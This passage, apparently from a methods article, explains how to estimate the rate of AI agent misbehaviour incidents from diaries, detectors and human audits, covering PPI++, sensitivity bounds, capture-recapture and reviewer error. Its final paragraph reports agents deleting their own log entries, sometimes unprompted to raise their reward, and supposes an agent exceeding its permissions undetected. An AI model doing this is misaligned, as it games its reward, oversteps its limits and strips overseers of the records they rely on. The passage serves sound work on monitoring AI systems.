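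A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's verdicts less weight when they are less reliable. Here the best weight is about 0.47, which shrinks the margin to 166 incidents and puts the rate between 3.3 and 5.0 percent. Achieving the same gain with human audits alone would take about 580 more audited sessions.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using people's real choices between pairs of AI answers. They gave the methods a tenth of the human choices and AI verdicts on the rest. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be of much use. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. The AI judges were poor, which affects the Rogan-Gladen formula more than the other methods.

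The method mainly requires that reviewers choose the human-read sessions at random and that nobody uses those sessions to train or adjust the model. Otherwise the model will look more accurate than it is, and the interval will be too narrow. Rare incidents remain difficult even for advanced versions of the method. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found that, with few human labels, its intervals for one set of rare events contained the true value far less often than intended.

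### Bounds when sensitivity is unknown

Without an audit or an earlier study, researchers can conclude from the 240 confirmed entries only that at least 1.2 percent of sessions contained an incident. In principle, every session without an entry could also have contained an incident.

A useful upper limit requires an assumption about sensitivity, which researchers should state as a range. If sensitivity is between 0.2 and 0.6, the total is between 400 (240/0.6) and 1,200 (240/0.2) incidents, and the rate is between 2 and 6 percent. Researchers can't simply borrow the range for seizure diaries, because accuracy varied so much even among people with the same condition. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), which corrects human reviews of machine vibration recordings, uses different ranges for clear and difficult recordings. It assumes that reviewers wrongly flag 5 to 10 percent of the clear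 ones and 15 to 30 percent of the difficult ones.

The same approach can test a trend. If sensitivity could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 in each of two months, confirmed entries must more than double before researchers can conclude that misbehaviour increased.

Researchers can also put bounds on capture-recapture by assuming how strongly the two sources depend on each other. In the earlier example, 120 incidents were only in the diary, 180 only in the detector's list and 120 in both. Let *g* be the factor by which the odds of a diary entry are higher for incidents that the detector found than for those it missed. The total is then:

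420 + *g* × 120 × 180/120 = 420 + 180*g*

If the sources are independent, *g* is 1 and the total is 600. If *g* could be as high as 3, the total could reach 960. The audit's figure of 831 corresponds to a *g* of about 2.3. Theodoro tried similar bounds on his agent logs. With a limit of 1.5, the bounds contained the true count in 271 of 277 runs, but he picked the limits after seeing the results.

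### Incidents that the reviewers miss too

All these corrections treat the reviewers' verdicts as true. Because each incident in the audit represents almost 20 incidents, a few reviewer errors change the estimated rate substantially. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 percent of uneventful sessions, about ten of their 30 audit incidents are false, and the true rate is 3.2 percent instead of 4.2.

Incidents that reviewers miss make the estimated rate too low. If reviewers catch only three-quarters of the incidents in sessions without a diary entry, those sessions contain 788 incidents instead of 591, and the true rate is 5.1 percent. To help reviewers catch rare cases, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) recommends giving them feedback on a set of cases with known answers, in which positives are more common, and asking them for probabilities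 instead of yes-or-no answers.

Researchers can correct for these mistakes if they can measure them against a better record. In epilepsy, that record is a full video and brain recording. Viana and colleagues cite a study in which specialists who checked only the seizures flagged by software found 67 percent of the seizures on the full recording. For AI sessions, researchers could compare some transcripts with the files and network logs, then scale up the audit's count to allow for the incidents that the transcripts missed.

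Some incidents leave no trace in any record that researchers hold. Theodoro cites a study in which AI agents deleted entries from their own logs when someone asked them to, and sometimes unprompted when doing so raised their reward. If an agent does this after exceeding its permissions and leaves no other sign, the diarist, the detector and the reviewers will all miss the incident. The estimate would stay at 831 however many such incidents there were.
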